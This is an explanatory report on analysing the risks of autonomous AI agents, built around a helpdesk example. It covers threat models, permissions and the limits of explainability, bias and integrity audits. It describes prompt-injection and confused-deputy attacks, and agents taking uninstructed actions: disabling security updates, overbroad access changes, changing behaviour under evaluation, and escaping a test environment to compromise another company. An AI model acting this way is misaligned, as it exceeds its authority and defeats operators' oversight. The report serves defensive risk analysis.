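# Risk analysis for autonomous AI agents that act across networks and software environments

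## What AI agents are and what a risk analysis does

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. A person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can send an email, change a record or run a program without waiting for a person to decide. Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers' queries, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government.

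A risk analysis of an agent covers what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it would be, what would prevent or limit it, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of this depends on the tools, accounts and networks the agent can reach, so the analysis has to include them as well as the model. For example, a model that can do little damage with a read-only search tool can do a great deal with an administrator's account.

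### The agent loop and the parts around the model

Reid and colleagues break the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts on its environment with the tools it has, and takes in the outcome, after which the cycle starts again. By "plan" they mean only that the model produces output which people would associate with planning if it came from a human. In an ordinary automated workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, even if one of them uses a language model. An agent's next step depends on what earlier steps return, so it can try a second approach when the first fails. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that this flexibility makes it impossible to list all of an agent's possible actions beforehand.

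The model produces only text or similar output. The harness is the software that turns this output into actions and returns their results to the model. When the output contains a tool call, which is a request to do something such as read a file or look up a customer, the harness carries it out. The harness can also stop at chosen points and wait for a person's approval. Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" for the extra software that supplies particular tools or memory, though in everyday use "harness" often covers both.

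An agent's tools range from web browsers and databases to code interpreters and, increasingly, industrial equipment. Tang and Saadé warn that several low-risk tools used in sequence can allow something that none of them allows alone. For example, an agent that can both read a customer list and send email can send the list to a stranger, although either tool alone carries only a modest risk. Memory keeps information within a task and sometimes between sessions, so a wrong entry can affect work weeks later.

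Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens with which an agent identifies itself to other systems, and they largely determine what those systems let it do. An agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some agents can also start sub-agents, which take over part of the task. A sub-agent needs permissions too, and Reid and colleagues would generally limit these to a subset of the parent agent's.

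### An IT ticket in six tool calls

Suppose an employee in the finance department reports that she cannot open a shared folder, and the company's AI helpdesk agent takes the ticket. The agent might resolve this ordinary request with six tool calls.

| Tool call | What changes outside the model | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the ticket and mark it "in progress" | Human technicians now leave the ticket alone | Return it to the queue |
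| 2. Look up the employee in the staff directory | Personal data passes into the harness and its logs | Delete every logged copy |
| 3. Search the internal help pages for the access rule | Almost nothing, beyond a log entry | Nothing to undo |
| 4. Add the employee to the group that may open the folder | She can open everything that the group can open | Remove her from the group; any files she has copied stay copied |
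| 5. Restart the file-sharing service | Other users lose their connection for a minute | Users reconnect, but may have lost unsaved work |
| 6. Email the employee and close the ticket | She acts on the message, and the ticket leaves the queue | Send a correction and reopen the ticket |

The rest of the run depends on the search in call 3, although the search itself changes almost nothing. If the help page is out of date, the agent may add the employee to a group that can also open the payroll folder. Every later call then succeeds technically, and no error appears in the log. Tang and Saadé describe the general pattern, in which an agent's reasoning error leads to a wrong action and the agent may complete a flawed plan before anyone notices. In their example, an agent correctly reallocates servers according to its plan but breaks company policy by favouring one department's work over another's.

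An outsider can also plant text in a help page or a ticket. If the agent mistakes that text for an instruction, the result is a prompt injection.

### Risk, and the chain from cause to harm

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Suppose the helpdesk agent handles 2,000 tickets a month and sends one in fifty to the wrong team. Staff can correct the 40 misrouted tickets that result each month. If the agent also gives the wrong person access to payroll data once in 10,000 tickets, that happens about every five months, which many companies would not accept. Reid and colleagues conclude that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments.

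They also provide a causal chain for reasoning about such failures. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely without being a failure itself. It leads through some mechanism to a failure mode, which is a specific way the system can fail. If nothing contains the failure, the consequence is harm to someone or a loss of control over the system. Prevention controls act before the failure by removing the risk factor or interrupting the mechanism. Recovery controls act once the failure is under way, by detecting it and limiting the harm. Both kinds depend on groundwork such as identity records and logs, and someone has to test that the controls work. The chain also branches, since one risk factor can lead to several failure modes and one control can address more than one of them.

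A scenario from the five countries' agencies fits this chain. An organisation runs an agent that sorts customer support tickets and fetches account details. It adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, it can carry out sensitive account operations that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

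The risk factors here are the unreviewed component, the stored permissions and the weak separation between agents. An organisation could have all of them for years without an incident. The failure mode is a confused deputy, a trusted agent that uses its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The consequences are unauthorised access to data and financial manipulation. A permission check at every request would be a prevention control, and an alert that suspends the agent's credentials would be a recovery control. Separation between agents is harder to classify because engineers have to build it in advance, but much of its value comes after the first failure, when it keeps the attacker away from the refunds.

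### Four terms for describing a deployment

A threat model is a structured account of what could cause harm, by what route, to which assets, and under what assumptions. For the helpdesk agent, it would cover both an outsider who plants text in a ticket and an honest mistake about which group to change.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that breaks the rule because it can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

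The blast radius is the set of systems, data and people that one failure or compromise can affect. A mistake by the helpdesk agent can affect the whole company if its account can edit every group, but only one group's files if the account can edit just that group.

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action's effects. It can differ sharply from one step of a task to the next. In the ticket example, removing a group membership takes seconds, but recalling copied files may be impossible.

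### How long a task agents can complete

The likelihood of failure depends partly on how hard the task is for the agent. The best-known measure of this difficulty comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported METR's estimate of this horizon for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

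Stronger models have come out since, but the test was running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Outside checks support the trend more strongly than the exact hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

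On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

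A 12-hour horizon means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can safely work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a task again would therefore often not help. A 99% horizon would be useful to the operator of a helpdesk agent, who needs to know about rare failures, but METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

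METR's standard tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a program can score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026), compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR-style numbers from a general capability index, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met its standard for an employee.

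A completion score is also insufficient for a risk analysis because it doesn't measure what else the agent changed while doing the task. Tang and Saadé similarly criticize agent benchmarks in general for rarely covering safety or reliable compliance with policy.

### Where AI risk frameworks came from

AI risk assessment developed around systems that score, classify or generate something for a human to use, such as a credit rating, a label on a scan or a draft letter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, when few organisations used agents. The voluntary framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Reid and colleagues still cited the "measure" part of its online playbook in their August 2026 study, having consulted it that May. For guidance on single agents, however, they refer readers to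 newer documents, including the five-country guidance and a list of the top ten agent risks from the security project OWASP.

In the older setting, a person stood between the output and its effect, which was a safeguard that was easy to overlook. Tang and Saadé argue that existing governance still assumes human users, separate transactions and fairly static software. Audits of explainability, bias, fairness and model integrity come from the same setting and leave out much of what an agent does through its tools.

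The agencies recommend handling agents within established cyber security frameworks rather than creating a separate discipline for them, but they concede that the relevant standards are immature and that rules designed for human staff do not always apply to agents. For now, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the helpdesk agent could look up the access rule and draft a reply, but letting it open a finance folder without a person's approval would be hard to defend.

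## What explainability, bias, fairness and model-integrity checks leave out

An explainability check usually covers one prediction. Bias and fairness checks compare how a system treats different people, and a model-integrity check covers a file. None of these checks covers an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of steps, tool calls and observations in one task. All four can reveal problems, but an agent can pass all of them and still do serious damage through its tools.

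### Explaining one prediction

Explainability methods give people some account of why a model produced an output. One widely used family, additive feature attribution, splits a prediction into contributions from the separate inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined the family in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), together with SHAP, its best-known method. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) gives the general form:

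g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₙz′ₙ

Here g is a simple explanation model that stands in for the real one, and φ₀ is the baseline prediction. Each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the φ beside it is that feature's contribution. SHAP calculates the contributions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction when added.

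Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a helpdesk ticket is urgent. It predicts 0.30 with no information about the ticket, 0.50 given only that the ticket mentions payroll, 0.40 given only that the sender works in finance, and 0.70 given both facts.

| Order | "Payroll" adds | "Finance" adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Finance first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

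The baseline and the two contributions add up to the prediction (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70), a property researchers call local accuracy. The exact calculation becomes impractical with many features. The original general-purpose approximation assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022).

An auditor can also test whether the ranking of features stays the same when the input changes slightly. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on two classifiers that sort job postings into IT and other work. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a neural network. A good result means the auditor has a stable account of what influenced a single prediction.

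The same method can explain a single step of an agent's work. When the helpdesk agent adds an employee to a group, an attribution would probably point to the text of the help page the agent has just read. That would be correct, but it would not show that the page was out of date or that the group also had access to the payroll folder, because neither fact was in the input.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that SHAP's assumptions fail for an agent system as a whole. SHAP needs a meaningful result for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of a system's n parts. A classifier can still score a ticket when some of the words are missing, but an agent fails without the part that reads its input. If a task needs retrieval, planning and tool execution, seven of the eight subsets fail, and each part receives a Shapley value of one third. These scores confirm only that the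 task needs all three parts, which the designer already knew.

In *AgentSHAP*, Horovicz (2025) tested agents with different subsets of their tools and used Shapley values to estimate how much each tool mattered to the response. Ten tools have 1,024 possible subsets, so the method tests only a sample. On the API-Bank benchmark, the scores were consistent between runs and separated relevant tools from irrelevant ones. Shapley values are therefore useful for agents. However, a high score means only that a tool mattered to the response, so a tool used to open a payroll folder without permission would get one too.

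Explaining each part separately also leaves the problem of combining the explanations. Saliency maps highlight pixels, attention weights highlight words or parts of words, and logs list actions, with no common scale for comparing them. Zhu and colleagues describe an early error in reading the environment that narrows the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and causes a visible failure only after seven. They infer this from how these systems work and do not support it with an experiment.

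### Explaining a whole trajectory

Chaduvula and colleagues tested the idea on logs of one agent doing 50 airline customer-service tasks and another doing 33 web research tasks. A separate language model, GPT-5, read each log without knowing whether the task had succeeded and marked violations of six rules, including choosing suitable tools and keeping a consistent record of the situation. On the airline tasks, the agent broke the record-keeping rule in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. It succeeded 38% of the time when it broke the rule and 74% when it did not.

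The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked following the user's intent as the most important rule overall and record-keeping second, but it could not locate the mistake in a particular run. The log review at least showed which rule the agent had broken.

This evidence is thin. The record-keeping result depends on 16 runs that broke the rule, ten of which failed. The published rates imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's summary lists 28 and 22. Only two of the web tasks succeeded, so comparisons for those tasks mean little. Successful airline runs broke the rule on correct tool use more often than failed ones, so a broken rule is not necessarily the cause of a failure. The researchers leave human checks of GPT-5's marks to future work.

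Research on failure attribution is more exacting because it compares the answers with human labels. The aim is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. Automated methods correctly named the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2%.

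Methods have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact step at fault in 52.7% of the same 184 failures. It records which steps used content from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the error.

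Stronger models alone don't explain this gain. When Deng and colleagues showed the same models the whole log at once and asked for the decisive step, accuracy was only 15 to 18%. DeFA reached 80.3% on a newer dataset in which researchers had deliberately inserted the errors, but that dataset is much easier, since the simple approach scored about 70% on it.

Accuracy also depends on the type of system. *FALAT* (2026), which describes another search method, reports 46.0% accuracy on algorithm-assembled systems but 29.1% on hand-built ones. Companies that deploy carefully designed systems will probably see results nearer the lower figure. Training a specialised model might help, but the step-by-step labels this requires are costly and often ambiguous (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026).

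An auditor who relies on an answer that is 52.7% accurate gets the wrong step almost half the time. Even a complete log may not establish the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one log can support several causal explanations, and that the last visible error may only be where the problem became apparent.

Failure attribution also starts only after someone has recognised that a run failed. If an agent completes its task but does something harmful along the way, people may not think to look for a decisive error.

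### Bias and fairness

Bias and fairness tests differ in their unit of analysis, though auditors often treat the two together. A bias test can compare a matched pair of cases that differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or religion. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) applies this design to a simulated hospital with too few beds, pairing each patient with one who has the same clinical severity and story but differs in one demographic attribute.

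A difference in treatment within a pair then points to that attribute if the model would treat the same patient the same way twice, but agents often don't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, so an auditor has to repeat each pair many times. The hospital simulation also splits the decision among several agents, one of which reviews the others' work. This could make bias rarer, more common or harder to locate, and testing a single agent cannot show which.

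Fairness measures compare whole groups. A common one is the difference in selection rates:

D = P(selected | group A) − P(selected | group B)

Suppose an agent screens job applications and invites 60 of 200 women and 90 of 250 men to interview. The selection rates are 30% and 36%, so the difference, D, is −6 percentage points. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on the number of applicants, their qualifications and the law that applies.

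A value near zero shows that the agent selected the two groups at similar rates over these decisions, but the agent may still have chosen the wrong people or treated the groups differently during the process. For example, it could invite equal shares of both groups but search the social media accounts of women only. An auditor could catch this by comparing how often the agent ran such searches for each group. Fairness measures can therefore cover parts of a trajectory, but someone has to choose the right step to count. Researchers have begun to study discrimination in agents' actions, for example in *AgentFairBench* (2026) and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026).

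Different kinds of unfairness also need different audits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses statistics and demographic data to check for unequal outcomes, and content review to check for stereotypes and demeaning portrayals. Bias that builds up through feedback needs monitoring over time. An agent with memory could be prone to this kind of bias, since its earlier decisions can influence later ones.

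These audits remain necessary when agents make decisions about people. A hiring agent with restricted access can still reject qualified applicants because of their age, and a review of its permissions would not reveal the problem. The law also requires some of this work. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which addresses bias in the data for high-risk systems. For certain decisions by such systems, the Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

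### Model integrity

A model has integrity if nobody has tampered with or corrupted its weights, training data or outputs. To let others check the weights, the publisher usually runs the weights file through a hash function and signs the short fingerprint it produces. Before loading the model, the operator computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the signed one. Changing even one of the billions of weights changes the fingerprint, so a match is strong evidence that the operator has the file the publisher signed.

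The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent prove cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. They also recommend that operators check the integrity of the agent's task definitions and constraints.

A matching fingerprint does not establish that a model behaves well. If an attacker corrupted the training data before the publisher signed the model, the corrupted model's fingerprint will still match, so auditors need a separate record of where the data came from. The fingerprint also stays the same when an attacker plants text in a prompt injection or an administrator gives the agent too much access, because neither changes the model's weights.

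The model-integrity check is still worth doing because the other tests depend on it. If someone has replaced the model since the last bias audit, the audit's results describe a different model.

### An update agent that deletes the firewall logs

The six agencies' joint guidance includes a scenario that all four checks could miss. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies place the scenario under behaviour, one of their five risk categories. An organisation sets up an agent to install security patches on company devices and gives it broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs.

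The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent installs the patch and deletes the firewall logs because its permissions allow both. Those logs record which connections the firewall allowed or blocked, so without them investigators may be unable to tell what the insider did on the network.

The agencies do not run the four checks on this agent, but the likely results are easy to work out.

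| Check | What the auditor examines | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Which words led to the delete command | The request to clean up the logs, which is correct |
| Bias | The same request with the requester's name or sex changed | The agent deletes the logs each time |
| Fairness | Deletion rates for requests from two groups | 100% and 100%, a difference of zero |
| Model integrity | The fingerprint of the model file | It matches the publisher's |

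Explainability comes closest to catching the problem, because a careful reader of the explanation might notice that the agent deleted the logs. But by then the logs may be gone, and the explanation contains no error, since the agent deleted them because someone asked it to. Failure attribution would not help much either, because the agent did everything in the request.

The action was wrong because of facts outside the model. The insider had no authority to order the deletion, and the agent had write access that its job did not require. This makes the agent a confused deputy. An auditor could have compared the agent's permissions with its task and found the excess access before any insider used it, because installing patches does not normally require deleting firewall logs.

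The agencies still see a use for the older checks. They recommend interpretability tools for observing the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. They also want operators to watch for signs of bias, including in tool calls, memory and actions, which is much broader than comparing selection rates. But these items are part of a long list that also includes narrow permissions and, for this case, a rule that a person must approve any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

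### How existing frameworks cover agents

Many auditors work from a published framework, so gaps in the frameworks can become gaps in the audits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their July 2026 taxonomy of AI risks with 18 laws, standards and risk catalogues. For each risk category, they recorded whether each framework had a close match for at least one entry, only a weaker match, or none. The counts for four of their eight public categories are below.

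| Risk category | Frameworks with a close match | Only a weaker match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |

Three of the five close matches for agentic AI come from documents written for agents: the certification standard AIUC-1, a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance, and OWASP's list of the top ten agent risks. The other two come from IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, an academic catalogue of risks in regulations and company policies. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework have only weaker matches. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and NIST's profile for generative AI are among the 11 documents with no match.

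The researchers say the gap exists because agents came into wide use within about eighteen months, while laws and standards take years to negotiate. They conclude that an assessment against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will cover an agent only partially, and that auditors should also use one of the agent-specific documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is further limited because it governs whether an organisation has procedures such as an impact assessment, and an organisation can have all of them without anyone testing what its agent does.

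These counts warrant caution. The researchers work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, and its auditors made the comparisons by hand and describe them as tentative. A single matching entry is enough for a close match, so the table does not measure how thoroughly a framework covers a subject. The researchers write that every framework that directly covers agents dates from 2025 or later, but their table shows a close match with AIR 2024.

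The result also depends on how they divide the categories. They place several agent attacks, including tool misuse and memory poisoning, under security and misuse, where 11 frameworks have a close match. The row for agentic AI mainly covers what agents do autonomously and what goes wrong between several agents, so the gap may be smaller than it appears from that row.

Their own testing has a similar gap. In the example they publish in full, they grade an older model, GPT-4, on how often it revealed email addresses that users had put into its input. It revealed none without prompting, 51% after one demonstration of such a leak and 84% after three. This test is useful, but it covers only the text that a model produces. They have run the full testing process only on privacy and on bias and fairness. Agentic AI is not among the five areas for which they have defined such tests, although they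 mention a pilot.

### Whether agent risk is new

The risks posed by the update agent may not be entirely new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, an opinion column from October 2026, quotes a Forbes article that takes a similar view. The article argues that an agent that can call other software or change a configuration has privileges, so a company should manage it like any other privileged user, and calls this "a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form". Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, adds that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a stronger one under tight limits.

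The joint guidance partly supports this view. It treats agent security as part of ordinary cyber security because AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. But the NSA, the US agency that co-wrote the guidance, refers to the "unique risks" of agents in its announcement (NSA, 2026).

The update agent supports the inheritance view. Whichever model the agent uses, an engineer who knows nothing about language models could block the insider's request by removing the agent's write access to the logs. But the agent still changes the risk. An ordinary patching program with the same access couldn't act on a sentence about firewall logs, so the excess permission would probably have gone unused. Anyone who can send the agent a message may be able to use that permission.

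In another example from the agencies, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. This is harder to treat as an access problem because it involves no attacker or false identity, and a permissions review may find nothing to remove if managing updates is part of the agent's job. The analyst has to ask what the agent might do with access it legitimately holds.

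Human administrators also take shortcuts to meet a target, as a defender of the inheritance view could point out, but employers know roughly which shortcuts people take and can discipline someone who takes one. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good test result is weaker evidence for an agent than for an ordinary program.

Lorica applies the access argument to a 2026 test at OpenAI in which models left their test environment and compromised another company's systems. The safety filters were off for the test, and the network isolation was weaker than assumed. Lorica attributes the failure to these architecture and configuration decisions. But the models also reportedly exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which gave them access nobody had granted, so inherited permissions cannot be the whole explanation.

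Part of the disagreement is about which team should do the work. The agencies sensibly favor the security team, which already manages identities, permissions and incident response, because a separate AI team would have to duplicate much of this. That does not determine which methods the team should use. The same guidance describes traditional component-by-component analysis as insufficient for agents and recommends methods that examine how models, people, tools and safeguards interact, because many failures come from these interactions rather than from a flaw in any one part.

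The remaining disagreement is about whether an organisation can restrict an agent's access so far that nothing it chooses to do would cause serious harm. This is probably possible for an agent that can only search public documents, mostly through ordinary access control. An agent that patches servers or approves payments needs powers that can cause harm even when its permissions are correct, so the analysis also has to cover how the agent is likely to use them.

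## Mapping the deployment and building the threat model

An analyst has to know that an agent exists before comparing its permissions with its task. Many organisations have no complete list of their agents, so the work starts with an inventory of the agents and what each one can access. The threat model then describes how that access could lead to harm.

### The inventory

An inventory entry lists the agent's owner, identity and powers, the outside content it reads, and the people or agents that act on its output. An entry for the helpdesk agent might look like this, with some details invented for illustration.

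| Question | Helpdesk agent |
|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The IT support manager, by name |
| Which identity does it use? | Its own service account |
| What can it read? | Tickets, the staff directory and internal help pages |
| What can it write or change? | Tickets, group memberships, outgoing email and the state of the file-sharing service |
| What can it spend? | Up to $40 a day in model fees |
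| What can it delete? | Group memberships, but no files or logs |
| Which outside content reaches it? | Ticket text and attachments, including emails forwarded from outside the company |
| Who relies on its output? | A second agent, which uses the group lists to close the accounts of people who leave |

The analyst should list the folders that each group can open beside the agent's write access to group memberships. These folders are easy to forget because another team may start relying on the group lists long after launch.

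Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue the non-human identities behind an AI system before anything goes wrong. These include service accounts, keys, the chains of trust between services, and the tokens that let one service act on behalf of another. Saul also recommends mapping the data flows from end to end and working out in advance which parts the organisation can isolate without stopping its business.

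The tools need a separate inventory that records each tool's capabilities, permissions and rules of use. In the documentation for its agent risk scoring system, OWASP treats the lack of an authoritative tool inventory as a risk in itself.

An inventory also goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised role. Operators would regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that is not registered. Because an unregistered agent would stop working, its owner would have a reason to register it. These checks do little to stop an agent that uses an employee's login, because other systems identify it only as the employee.

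### How many agents organisations don't know about

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, half of them more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half of the sample reported high confidence and had also discovered unknown agents in the previous year.

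Survey respondents most often found these agents in internal scripting and automation (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An abandoned agent can keep its credentials for months, and by then nobody may remember why it needed them.

Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The press release doesn't explain how the respondents were chosen. Its headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents reported agents they had since found. A survey can't measure how many agents remain undiscovered.

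The incident figures are less consistent. In this survey, 65% reported an incident related to an AI agent in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which came out five days earlier and had a different sponsor, the security company Zenity, reports that 47% had a security incident involving an agent. The surveys' different wording may explain much of the gap, but neither number is precise enough to use as a base rate in a risk analysis.

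An organisation can know that an agent exists without knowing whose authority it uses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a third survey, which had 228 responses and was funded by Aembit, a company that sells identity software for agents. In that survey, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under human identities. Of the respondents, 74% said agents often received more access than they needed. Responsibility for agent identity and access also varied, with 28% naming the security team as the owner, 21% the developers and 19% the IT department.

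All three sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes, so the exact percentages are somewhat suspect. Even if they are off, an analyst should look for agents in places the official list doesn't cover, starting with scripts, plug-ins and automation features in software the company already uses.

### Three sources of harm

After mapping the deployment, the analyst can ask who or what would start the harm. An attacker may manipulate the organisation's agent. That agent may also take an uninstructed action, meaning a significant action outside its task that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Finally, an attacker may use their own agent against the organisation.

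Prompt injection is the best-known form of manipulation. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The agencies give the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware because of instructions in a phishing email. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an employee who asks an assistant to summarise an email thread in which someone outside the company has planted text. The assistant sends earlier messages and attachments to that person, even though the employee has made no mistake.

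Prompt injection is a way of getting an instruction into an agent, while the confused deputy problem concerns the authority with which the agent carries it out. The two often occur together, but the insider who got the update agent to delete the firewall logs didn't need to plant any text, because the agent accepted an open request. If an attacker injects an instruction into an agent with no useful privileges, the result may be no worse than a wrong answer.

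An agent can take uninstructed actions without any attacker being involved. Suppose the helpdesk agent can't work out which group should have access to a folder, so it opens the folder to the whole company and closes the ticket. The employee is satisfied and the ticket counts as a success. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US standards institute NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA, lists other possible actions, such as making unauthorised payments, contacting outside parties without authorisation, and exploiting a weakness left in a system by mistake.

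NIST and its co-authors advise organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so an agent might reach more than its permissions allow. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and an analyst can apply it less strictly to a helpdesk agent with six fixed tools. For a coding agent that can run its own programs, the analyst should include in the inventory the systems on the same network, even those the agent has no permission to use.

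The inventory won't include an agent that belongs to an attacker. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson (2026) distinguished incidents in which AI is the target from those in which it helps an attacker deceive people, for instance through better phishing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the campaigns added in October to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on computer systems. An attacker using AI might send the helpdesk several hundred false tickets, each tailored to a real employee. Even if the company uses no agents itself, the analyst has to ask whether its existing checks could handle that volume.

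An attack can fit more than one category. The agencies warn that an attacker can take over an organisation's agent and use it like a dishonest employee, stealing data while the agent appears to work normally. This attack begins as manipulation, and it makes sense to list it as such because the organisation still controls the agent's access.

NIST has also used a broader division in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on the May workshop. It separates attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A threat model has to separate misuse from unintended actions as well, because a criminal who misuses an agent wants it to cause harm, while the operator of an agent that takes an unintended action wants to prevent it.

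### Why a control incident excludes prompt injection

In the October document, NIST and its co-authors formally define the second source of harm, a *control incident*, as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An incident can occur during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

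A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the helpdesk agent tries to give the whole company access to the folder and the file system blocks the change, the attempt is probably a near-miss.

The document uses "super intelligence" where most others use "AI". But it defines an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools, so the definition also fits ordinary agents. According to the document, some of its practices may apply to companies that only deploy agents.

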